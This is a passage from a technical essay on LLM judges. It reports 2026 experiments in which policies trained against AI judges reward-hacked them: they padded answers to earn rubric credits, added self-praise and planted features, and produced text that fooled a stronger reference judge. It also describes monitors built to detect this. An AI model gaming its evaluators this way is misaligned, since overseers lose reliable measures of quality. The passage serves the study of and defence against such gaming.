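The best n is very sensitive to $b$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at $d$ = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per request. If $b$ is 0.4, it peaks at $d$ = 1.25, or about 12 answers, and the peak is half as high. Gao and colleagues found that $b$ fell smoothly as reward models got larger, and that more training data also reduced overoptimization. They think that $b$ mostly reflects the extremal form of Goodhart's law and that regressional noise lowers $a$.

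A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to where it started. In their experiments, the penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise its reference score. Its effect on quality was the same as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be carried over to the other.

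These formulas don't show how much human data a given amount of optimization requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address this with a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one request. People have made $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses. A policy that stays within a KL budget of $K$ can then gain at most

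$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term comes from a counting argument. $M$ comparisons involve at most 2$M$ responses, of which about 2$pM$ are relevant to the request. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2$pM$. A KL budget well above log($pM$) therefore can't improve quality further, and any further rise in the proxy score is error. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget grow in line with log($pM$), so doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.7 nats.

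They tested part of this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest reference score that best-of-n reached grew roughly with √log $M$. For the smallest reward model, √log $M$ explained 99.2% of the variation, log $M$ explained 99.0%, and √$M$ explained 80.3%, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The experiments measured the peak score but didn't test whether the best KL budget follows log($pM$), so the advice about budgets rests on the theory.

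A team with a judge prompt also can't put the size of its validation set into the formula, because in the theory everything known about quality comes from the comparisons. A judge model already has much relevant knowledge before anyone writes a prompt for it. That knowledge may support more optimization than the team's labels alone would, but the theory can't show how much.

### Agreement between requests and within them

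How much a team gains from best-of-n depends on how well the judge ranks answers to the same request. Most validation figures also reflect how well it separates answers to different requests. If a judge gives 90 to each of four good answers to an easy request and 30 to each of four poor answers to a hard one, its scores will correlate strongly with human scores, but they won't help the team choose among the four answers to either request.

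*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how much this matters in practice. The main test used 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each from Llama models. GPT-5, as the judge, scored every answer from 0 to 100, and scores supplied with the dataset served as the reference. Across all the answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But the judge's picks achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain, a measure Landesberg calls recovery, where 0% means choosing at random and 100% means always choosing the best answer. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

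This happens because differences between requests accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Within a request, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.27. Since little of the variance is within requests, this contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47. The rest comes from agreement about which requests got good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same request.

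In the normal model, recovery equals the correlation within a request. The best-of-16 judge, for example, achieved 1.25 of a possible 1.77, or 71%, and had a correlation of 0.71. Landesberg also tested five judge models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 of the requests, and the rule fits them well:

| Judge model | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a request | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
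| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

A smaller experiment gave a more extreme result. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each request, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. All the answers came from one policy, which is closer to what most teams do. However, the experiment covered only 24 requests, and the correlation within a request was 0.29, which would normally give a recovery of nearly 30%, so the 2.2% may be due in large part to chance. The result still shows that a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee useful selection.

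Tied scores made the problem worse. In the main test, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same request the same score 67% of the time. On a set of 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare two answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. But when choosing among four answers, comparing every pair led to lower recovery than scoring each answer separately, at 12% against 26% for GPT-4.1-mini and 69% against 80% for GPT-5, though these tests covered only 100 and 40 requests. Recalibrating the scores can't improve the ranking if it keeps them in the same order. It raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average and left recovery almost unchanged.

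A team that plans to select on the judge's scores should therefore validate the selection itself. It needs several answers to each request from its current policy, with human scores for all of them. It can then calculate the correlation within a request, the share of ties, how often the judge picks the answer that people rated highest, and recovery. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes worthwhile at a correlation within a request of about 0.4.

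The answers used to test a judge should be as close in quality as the ones it will have to choose between in use. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer for each request, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the other four answers.

The test should also use the same number of answers as the real system. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, found that judges were less accurate at picking a correct run from a group with four to seven flawed ones than at comparing it with one flawed run at a time. Some of that drop is arithmetic. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs, and whose mistakes are independent, would rank a correct run above five flawed ones only 59% of the time.

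Finally, the team should compare the judge's scores with human scores, both on the answers the judge picked and on randomly chosen answers. If the judge and the humans use the same scale, the inflation from selection is the gap between their scores on the picked answers minus the gap on the random ones. In the best-of-16 example, it would be 1.25. The result applies only to the policy and the number of answers per request that the team tested. As the rare-phrase example shows, a judge can look safe with 16 or even 100 answers per request and still do harm with 1,000.

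## What happened when policies were trained against judges

Agreement measured before training covers only the judge's grades of the starting policy's outputs. In several 2026 experiments, researchers trained policies on judges' scores and compared those scores with a more trusted reference, which shows how well the earlier agreement predicted the outcome. All the experiments used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each request and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

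### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained copies of Qwen 2.5 7B against two judges. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs more to run. "Reward hacking" means raising the score without raising the quality it stands for. The training used about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science requests, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met.

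A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Its reference score counted a criterion as met only if all three models agreed that it was. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with the panel's majority vote on the policy's answers to 1,000 requests in each field. The table gives shares of all criteria.

| Judge | Field | Agreement | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
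|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The 83% agreement includes the many criteria that both the judge and the panel marked as unmet. The untrained policy met only about 29% of the medical rubrics. Out of every 100 criteria, then, GPT-4o-mini credited roughly 33, and about 10 of those credits, or nearly a third, were wrong. A team that plans to train on a judge should check the share of wrong credits as well as agreement, because training teaches the policy to earn credits from the judge.

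To see how much of the later gain was false, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 requests after every 25 training steps. They looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,U}{\sum w\,N}.$$

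The sums run over every criterion of every test request. $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 for a new credit and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the criterion and 0 otherwise.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

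The starting level of 39% partly reflects the judge's ordinary mistakes, so the rise is better evidence of exploitation than the level. But the rate can also rise when a policy stops making real progress, because a smaller share of its new credits is earned, even if the policy has learned nothing harmful. The reference score helps distinguish this from exploitation. In the medical run, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept climbing. This means the policy was still finding ways to raise the judge's score after real progress had stopped.

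Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, followed the same pattern. GPT-4.1 graded the responses to 1,000 conversations. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 points by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues write that it lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is about 19%.) The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9 at step 350 and finished at 31.6. Training for too long on the weak judge therefore lowered quality somewhat, but the policy still finished well above its starting score.

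In this case, agreement with a panel of frontier models before training did predict which judge would do better, but agreement with people separated the two judges much less clearly. Mahmoud and colleagues also measured the models' agreement with medical and science experts on a different set of answers, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights pass and fail labels equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1. A team with only a few hundred human labels could easily have missed a gap of four to six points, or decided that the cheaper judge was good enough.

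The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on that test, so they matched the experts no better than GPT-OSS-120B did. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that it rejected under the strong judge. The comparison between the two judges is more reliable than either rate alone, although it rests on one training run per judge in each field.

### The judge's mistakes

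Across the four main runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 new credits. Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe the training judge's error in each case and sort the descriptions, which gave three types of failure. One medical criterion, which can illustrate all three, requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

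- The judge accepts part of a compound criterion (36% of cases). The answer compares plasma with red cells but never mentions dilution.
- The judge treats something implicit as if the answer had stated it (35%). The answer gives advice that makes sense only if the blood is diluted.
- The judge matches the topic instead of the claim (29%). The answer discusses changes to the blood during pregnancy in general terms.

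GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges. Training made the mistakes more frequent, but it hardly changed the mix and introduced no new types. This suggests that a team can find many of a judge's weak points before training by reading the validation cases where it wrongly gives credit.

### A warning sign that needs no second judge

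Calling three frontier models for every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sample ten answers to each of 300 requests, and calculate how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

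$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\big].$$

Here $y$ is an answer written with access to the rubric $C$, $x$ is the request, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative because the policy is more likely to write these answers when it can see the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write them without seeing the rubric.

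In all four runs, $\Delta$ closely followed the reference score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It peaked within 100 steps of the reference score's peak, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run. A team could have used the peak in $\Delta$ to decide when to stop training. In the medical runs under GPT-4o-mini, with policies of three sizes, stopping there would have left the reference score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its peak. Stopping where the training judge's score was highest would have left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below, so the benefit of using $\Delta$ was small.

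The measure requires access to the policy's probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer. It also uses the answers written with the rubric in view as the target, so if the rubric leaves out something important, the gap can keep closing while the answers get worse.

### When the rubric is the problem

This seems to have happened in the strong judge's medical run. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel models compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained policy's. The panel chose the trained policy's answers on 86% of requests when it was given the rubric, but chose the untrained policy's on 78% when it wasn't.

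| Rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A policy can earn most of that credit by writing more. Over the training run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and the number of incorrect claims rose.

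The size of the reversal depends on the instructions for the comparison without the rubric. Under these instructions, the models had to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. These standards are sensible, but they penalize the kind of answer that the rubrics had encouraged. On HealthBench requests, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points under the same instructions.

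Measuring agreement before training couldn't have revealed this problem, because it only tested whether the judge and the panel gave the same verdict on each criterion. A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers. A team that trains on a rubric also needs to check whether people prefer the higher-scoring answers overall. Using the better judge still helped, since the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as judge lowered overall quality by more than twice as much.

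### Similar agreement, opposite outcomes

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale found a much weaker link between agreement and outcome. They used the same kind of design as Gao and colleagues, with one strong model in place of people. This reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, Scale's strong judge. It scored about 164,000 outputs from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 judges. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

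Some judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning judges learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning before further training on its scores, but a few skipped the imitation. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, measured against GPT-OSS-120B on 738 outputs.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference score after policy training |
|---|---|---|
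| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | High |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitation | 85.1 | Low |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge didn't predict how well the policies trained on it would score with the reference judge. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained on it ended with low reference scores. Most policies trained on judges without reasoning eventually got the highest possible score, 9, from their own judge. With larger judges of this kind, reference scores peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined. A KL penalty didn't prevent the decline either, which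 fits the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues.

The two successful judges had both learned from the reference judge's reasoning. The amount of reasoning also mattered. An 8B judge that had imitated only very short reasoning reached an agreement of 79.9, and the policies trained on it exploited it badly. Going by the reference scores alone, it would be best to train policies on a judge that has learned from a stronger judge to reason at length.

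### When the reference judge is wrong too

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs and found that the policies with high reference scores had learned to write text that got high marks from judges without doing what the user had asked. One policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B on the 4B reasoning judge, did this in all of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. GPT-OSS-120B had rated these outputs highly, so the rise in the reference score did not reflect better responses.

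Changing the judge prompt didn't help. Liu and colleagues had already added safeguards after seeing similar outputs in a pilot study. They then rewrote the prompt several times to target this behavior, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to catch it.

A different judge on a public benchmark made the same mistake. In the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It chose the Llama policy's answers about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. The benchmark's requests differed from those used in training, and GPT-4.1 compared answers, while the training judge had scored them. On the benchmark's harder general prompts, the same policy scored only 39%, but another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86%. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did less well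 on the benchmark.

A team could therefore train on one AI judge, check the result with a stronger one, confirm it on a public benchmark and still end up with a useless policy. A second AI judge is a good check only if it doesn't share the first judge's mistakes. In this experiment, some shared mistakes were likely because GPT-OSS-120B was used to train the judge that the policy was trained against. GPT-4.1 played no part in the training, but OpenAI made both it and GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of models from several companies, like Scale's, might have done better, but the experiment didn't test one.

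A person would have noticed the problem after reading a handful of outputs. Before trusting a rise in scores from any AI judge, a team should read some of the outputs whose scores rose the most. This takes a few minutes and needs no formal labelling, though it can't replace human labels when the loss of quality is less obvious.

Scale's strong judge is the same model that these policies fooled, but Scale's runs lasted only about 475 steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the reference scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then rose sharply, which they take as a sign that the policies had discovered the trick. Scale's policy might have found a similar trick in a longer run. But it was graded on a list of specific criteria rather than given one overall score, and that may be harder to exploit.

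### Planting the error

In ordinary training, researchers don't know all of a judge's biases, so they can't easily tell which one a policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second checked whether the answer had a chosen feature. The reward was

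$$\text{reward}=\text{rubric score}+0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The four features were particular words, a warm closing tone, praise for the answer itself and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters on each feature twice, once on instruction-following tasks and once on HealthBench. Because they recorded the rubric score separately, they could see when the policy began to chase the bonus.

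Exploitation occurred in six of the eight runs. It was counted as starting at the step when the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both passed a threshold.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio early in training | Start of exploitation (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
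| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares the odds that a successful answer has the feature with the odds that an unsuccessful one does, over the first 60 steps. Exploitation mostly started early when the ratio was near 1. It started much later when the ratio was well below 1, because good answers tended to lack the feature and training for quality worked against it. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the order stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

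In the two runs without exploitation, the features were a warm tone in instruction-following tasks and the fixed format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced these features and so was rarely rewarded for them. Longer training might have changed that.

These results help explain why agreement is a poor guide. If a judge rewarded a feature that the starting policy seldom uses, like the rare phrase in the best-of-n example, this bias would barely lower agreement. How much harm it does depends on what the policy can learn to write, which is hard to tell from a sample of its current outputs.

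Exploitation also reduced real ability. IFBench uses code to check whether answers follow instructions. Clean training, on the rubric score alone, raised the policy's IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three exploited runs on instruction-following tasks fell to between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, and the exploited runs ended between 36.1 and 44.4.

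Arena-Hard, an AI-judged benchmark, did not show some of this damage. The run that rewarded self-praise had the lowest IFBench score, 23.7, but scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for clean training and 10.3 for the untrained policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge also rewarded the habits the policy had picked up.

They also built an AI agent to look for exploitation in training logs. It reads the requests, rubrics, outputs and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early outputs with late ones, guesses which feature has spread and narrows down when the spread began. The agent found exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of when it began was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that looked at each checkpoint separately missed three of the six. A fixed phrase or closing line can look harmless until it appears in most answers.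 The comparison covered only exploited runs, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Cases where the score held up

Training on a judge doesn't always go wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) trained a small policy, Qwen3 1.7B, on mathematics problems. The reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that the final answer was correct. The judge had about 27 billion parameters and didn't see the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated these estimates beforehand on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, so that answers given an 80% probability, for example, would be right about 80% of the time.

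The researchers used the answer key to check the reward on all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during 100 training steps. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout, whereas exploiting the judge would have pushed it above. On MATH500, a test of 500 held-out problems, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Training on random rewards gave 72.8%, so the judge's scores had caused the improvement.

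Calibration probably isn't why the policy failed to exploit the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the same training with an ordinary judge built on the same model. Its probabilities were less accurate, but they also stayed too low, by 9 to 13 points. The policy improved to 75.5%, and the difference between the two trained policies was within the noise.

The calibrated judge became less accurate when the problems changed. On 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, it gave answers an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. The cause was the change in problems, not the policy exploiting the judge, since the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10% during the 50 steps of training. The policy still gained 1.9 points on MATH500. All the results come from one policy, one subject and one run per reward, and the judge is a product of the authors' company.

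*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), a study of judge replacement, also tested a milder kind of optimization, in which no model's weights changed. A language model revised 40 research proposals over six rounds, using a judge's feedback each time. When the judge scored the final versions afresh, they had improved by 0.30 standard deviations. For 20 of the proposals, Zhang and Yang also made a version with generic revisions, without a judge's feedback. Judges from another model family scored the versions revised with feedback only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the generic revisions, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.30.

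Zhang and Yang conclude that the loop produced no judge-specific gain of 0.26 standard deviations or more, though effects of 0.10 to 0.25 remain possible. The comparison is somewhat indirect because it uses judges outside the loop to detect gains specific to the judge inside it. An early check on nine proposals appeared to show a significant difference, but the difference disappeared in the full sample. A team that checks only a few outputs for exploitation could be similarly misled.

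### What separates the cases

The strength of the judge is the best-supported explanation, because Scale's runs changed only the judge. Policies also took longer to exploit the larger judges in Liu and colleagues' runs. But agreement measures only part of this strength. The six judges in Liu and colleagues' results table differed by less than five points in agreement, and how a judge had learned to reason mattered more. Even then, the policies trained against the judges that looked best had learned to fool the reference judge.

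Longer training gives a policy more chances to find a judge's errors. In six of Wang and colleagues' runs, the policy eventually exploited the judge, but four of those runs showed no exploitation at step 100, where Agnihotri and Kapoor stopped. The studies differ in the number of answers per step, the learning rate and the task, so none of them establishes a safe number of steps. A team that extends a run needs to check the outputs again, even if earlier checks found no problems.

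The idea that checkable answers protect a judge is only a conjecture. It is plausible because a judge that has to decide whether a final answer is correct should be less likely to reward length or tone. But none of these experiments compared checkable and open-ended tasks with the same judge and amount of training. Zhou's programming experiment, in which wrong answers became more convincing during training, also counts against the conjecture. Those programs could be checked with unit tests, but the judge was a small model and didn't run them.

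Agnihotri and Kapoor say their result may depend on the judge being much larger than the policy. That may be true, but the Llama policy that fooled GPT-OSS-120B had only 8 billion parameters. The revision loop may have been safe because it never changed a model's weights, or because six rounds is very little optimization.

None of the experiments on open-ended tasks had people score outputs throughout training, so they don't show how much quality a typical run loses by human standards. They do show that judges' scores can diverge from a stronger model's verdicts, and in one case that both can be badly wrong.

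## What changes when the judge model is replaced

A judge prompt validated on one model may not be valid on another, even if the requests, policy and prompt stay the same. A prompt might ask for 8 out of 10 when an answer is "strong" with "minor flaws", but the judge model's training determines which answers it treats as strong and which flaws it treats as minor. The team also revised the prompt until the original model's verdicts matched the human labels, so some of the wording corrects tendencies that another model may not share.

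Replacing the judge model can change scores substantially, even if the prompt stays the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), two versions of Claude Sonnet used the same prompt to score the same 977 student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Version 4.6 scored them 133 points lower on average than version 4.5. Anyone tracking the class average across that update could have mistaken the change of model for a sharp decline in the students' writing.

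### How the model behind a judge changes

Sometimes a team chooses to switch because a newer model is better or cheaper. Often the provider makes the change.

An alias such as "gemini-flash-latest" points to whichever model the provider currently assigns to it. According to Google's change log for the Gemini API, this alias moved to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Naming a specific model doesn't always prevent such a change. On October 8, 2026, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been out for eight weeks, to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. A judge built on Gemini 3.7 Flash would have kept returning scores with no error message, but the scores would have come from a different model.

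A pinned snapshot is a dated model version, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", that the provider undertakes not to alter while it offers it. Pinning protects a team from moving aliases, but only until the snapshot retires. OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* both publish minimum notice periods. As of December 2026, the terms were:

| Service | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
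|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 for specialized variants, but possibly 2 weeks for previews | Rejected |
| Claude API | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Fail with an error |
| Gemini API | Varied in 2026, for example 15 weeks for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11 days for Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Sometimes go to a successor model |

OpenAI may give shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. Its schedule also gives the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots only three months, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. Other platforms that sell the same models can set their own dates and rules. According to Google Cloud's *model versions* page, for example, a request for a retired model typically returns an error. An error is the better outcome for a judge because the team notices it.

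Providers are retiring many of the judge models that researchers have tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on November 30, 2026, and GPT-4o mini, the weak judge in Scale's training experiment, shuts down in January. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay study, when the provider restricted it as a legacy model, so that judge never scored the English essays.

Pinning a model snapshot doesn't guarantee identical scores. Zhang and Yang point out that a provider can change how it serves a model without telling users, and Sunkavalli suggests that numerical precision and how requests are batched could shift scores. A team controls these factors only if it keeps its own copy of an open model and the software that runs it.

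The judge's sampling settings may not carry over to a new model. Anthropic removed temperature and two related sampling parameters from the October 2026 version of its API, and Google deprecated the same three in July. A team that validated its judge at temperature 0 may therefore be unable to use that setting with the replacement. Sunkavalli's results suggest that losing it makes scores less consistent without changing their average much. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed each judge's average by at most 9 points out of 1,000, but temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores of the same essay.

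### Three ways the scores can change

Zhang and Yang describe the score that judge version $v$ gives to item $x$ as

$$s_v(x)=g_v\big(w_v^{\top}z(x)+b_v\big).$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of assessments on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights $w_v$ determine how much each criterion counts, and the offset $b_v$ raises or lowers every total. The function $g_v$ turns the total into a score that always rises with the total. A new version can change the weights, the offset or the function, and each change needs a different remedy.

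- **The origin moves.** Only $b_v$ changes, so the new judge is harsher or more lenient but ranks items as before. The team can calibrate, which means converting old scores to the new scale or moving its pass mark.
- **The order changes.** The relative weights in $w_v$ change, and some pairs of items swap places. The team has to rescore the items with the new judge or keep the old one.
- **The scores stop discriminating.** $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, so good and bad items get almost the same score. The team should withhold the new judge.

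This simplification assumes that both versions make the same assessments and differ only in how they combine them. Zhang and Yang had a language model compare the two versions' written reasons on proposals whose score had changed by at least a point. The versions gave the same assessment but a different score in 46% of these cases for one pair of judges, and in under 20% for the other two pairs. No one checked the model's classifications against human ones. Even so, the three categories are useful because a team can tell them apart from the scores alone.

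### Three upgrades scored on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang's main experiment used 348 machine-learning research proposals from conference submissions, with soundness ratings from human reviewers. Forty-eight served as anchors: 12 clean proposals, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300 formed the pool. Three pairs of open models scored the proposals with an identical prompt, and the researchers kept the exact weights fixed, which no commercial API would have allowed.

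| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, anchors (standard deviations) | 0.31 higher | 0.30 lower | 0.65 higher |
| Average score, pool (standard deviations) | 0.33 higher | 0.11 lower | 0.45 higher |
| Gap between clean and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Rank correlation of old and new scores | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
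| Top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Two of these three newer judges were clearly more lenient, and the small drop for Gemma on the pool could be noise. These results do not support the assumption, which some teams use in planning, that newer judges are harsher.

The main problem with Mistral is that version 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, which the average doesn't show. At most 7% of proposals could have scored higher, so more than three-quarters of its top 30% were chosen by tie-break. Picking proposals at random would have replaced 70% of the old selection, not much more than the 59% in the table.

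Nothing else about Mistral 3.2's output looked broken. All 252 outputs that Zhang and Yang checked contained a readable score, and the written justifications were specific to each proposal, so a team that spot-checked the justifications would have seen nothing wrong. When the prompt asked only for a list of defects, Mistral 3.2 listed slightly more for flawed anchors than for clean ones, which Mistral 3.1 did not. The failure was also limited to this task. On 48 pieces of Python code, half with a planted bug, Mistral 3.2 was much more lenient than 3.1 but separated good code from bad nearly as well.

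Replacing a model isn't the only cause of turnover, because a judge's scores also vary between runs. When each judge scored the pool a second time, its own top 30% changed by 11% to 29% for the Qwen and Gemma models and by 38% for Mistral 3.1. Beyond this noise, the new version added about 12 points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. (These figures come from a separate comparison with total turnover between 34% and 52%, so they can't be subtracted from the table.)

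A change in rankings after the judge model is replaced isn't always harmful. Gemma 4's scores correlated with the reviewers' soundness ratings at 0.59, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges, so switching to it from any of the others would have given a team better rankings, despite the break in continuity with its old ones.

Zhang and Yang also tested whether differences in knowledge of a proposal's subject explained the gap between the two versions' scores. Giving both versions the same list of facts reduced the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations. Irrelevant facts had at least as much effect, so adding background to the prompt is unlikely to restore the old scores. However, a model extracted the facts, and evidence chosen by experts might narrow the gap more.

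### Why one mapping can't restore the old ranking

Calibration fits a single function from old scores to new ones, using items that both judges have scored, and then applies it to all other items. Suppose the old judge weighted soundness and novelty equally, and the new one gives soundness three times the weight of novelty. One proposal has 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another has 4 and 8. The old judge gave both a 6, but the new judge gives the first a 7 and the second a 5. Any function of the old score gives both proposals the same new score. The best choice is 6, which is correct on average but off by a point for each proposal.

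The same reasoning applies to any change in the relative weights. If the proposals are varied enough, some pair will differ by a trade-off that the old judge scored as an improvement and the new judge scores as a loss. Zhang and Yang prove that no function that preserves or fully reverses the order of the old scores can then reproduce the new ranking.

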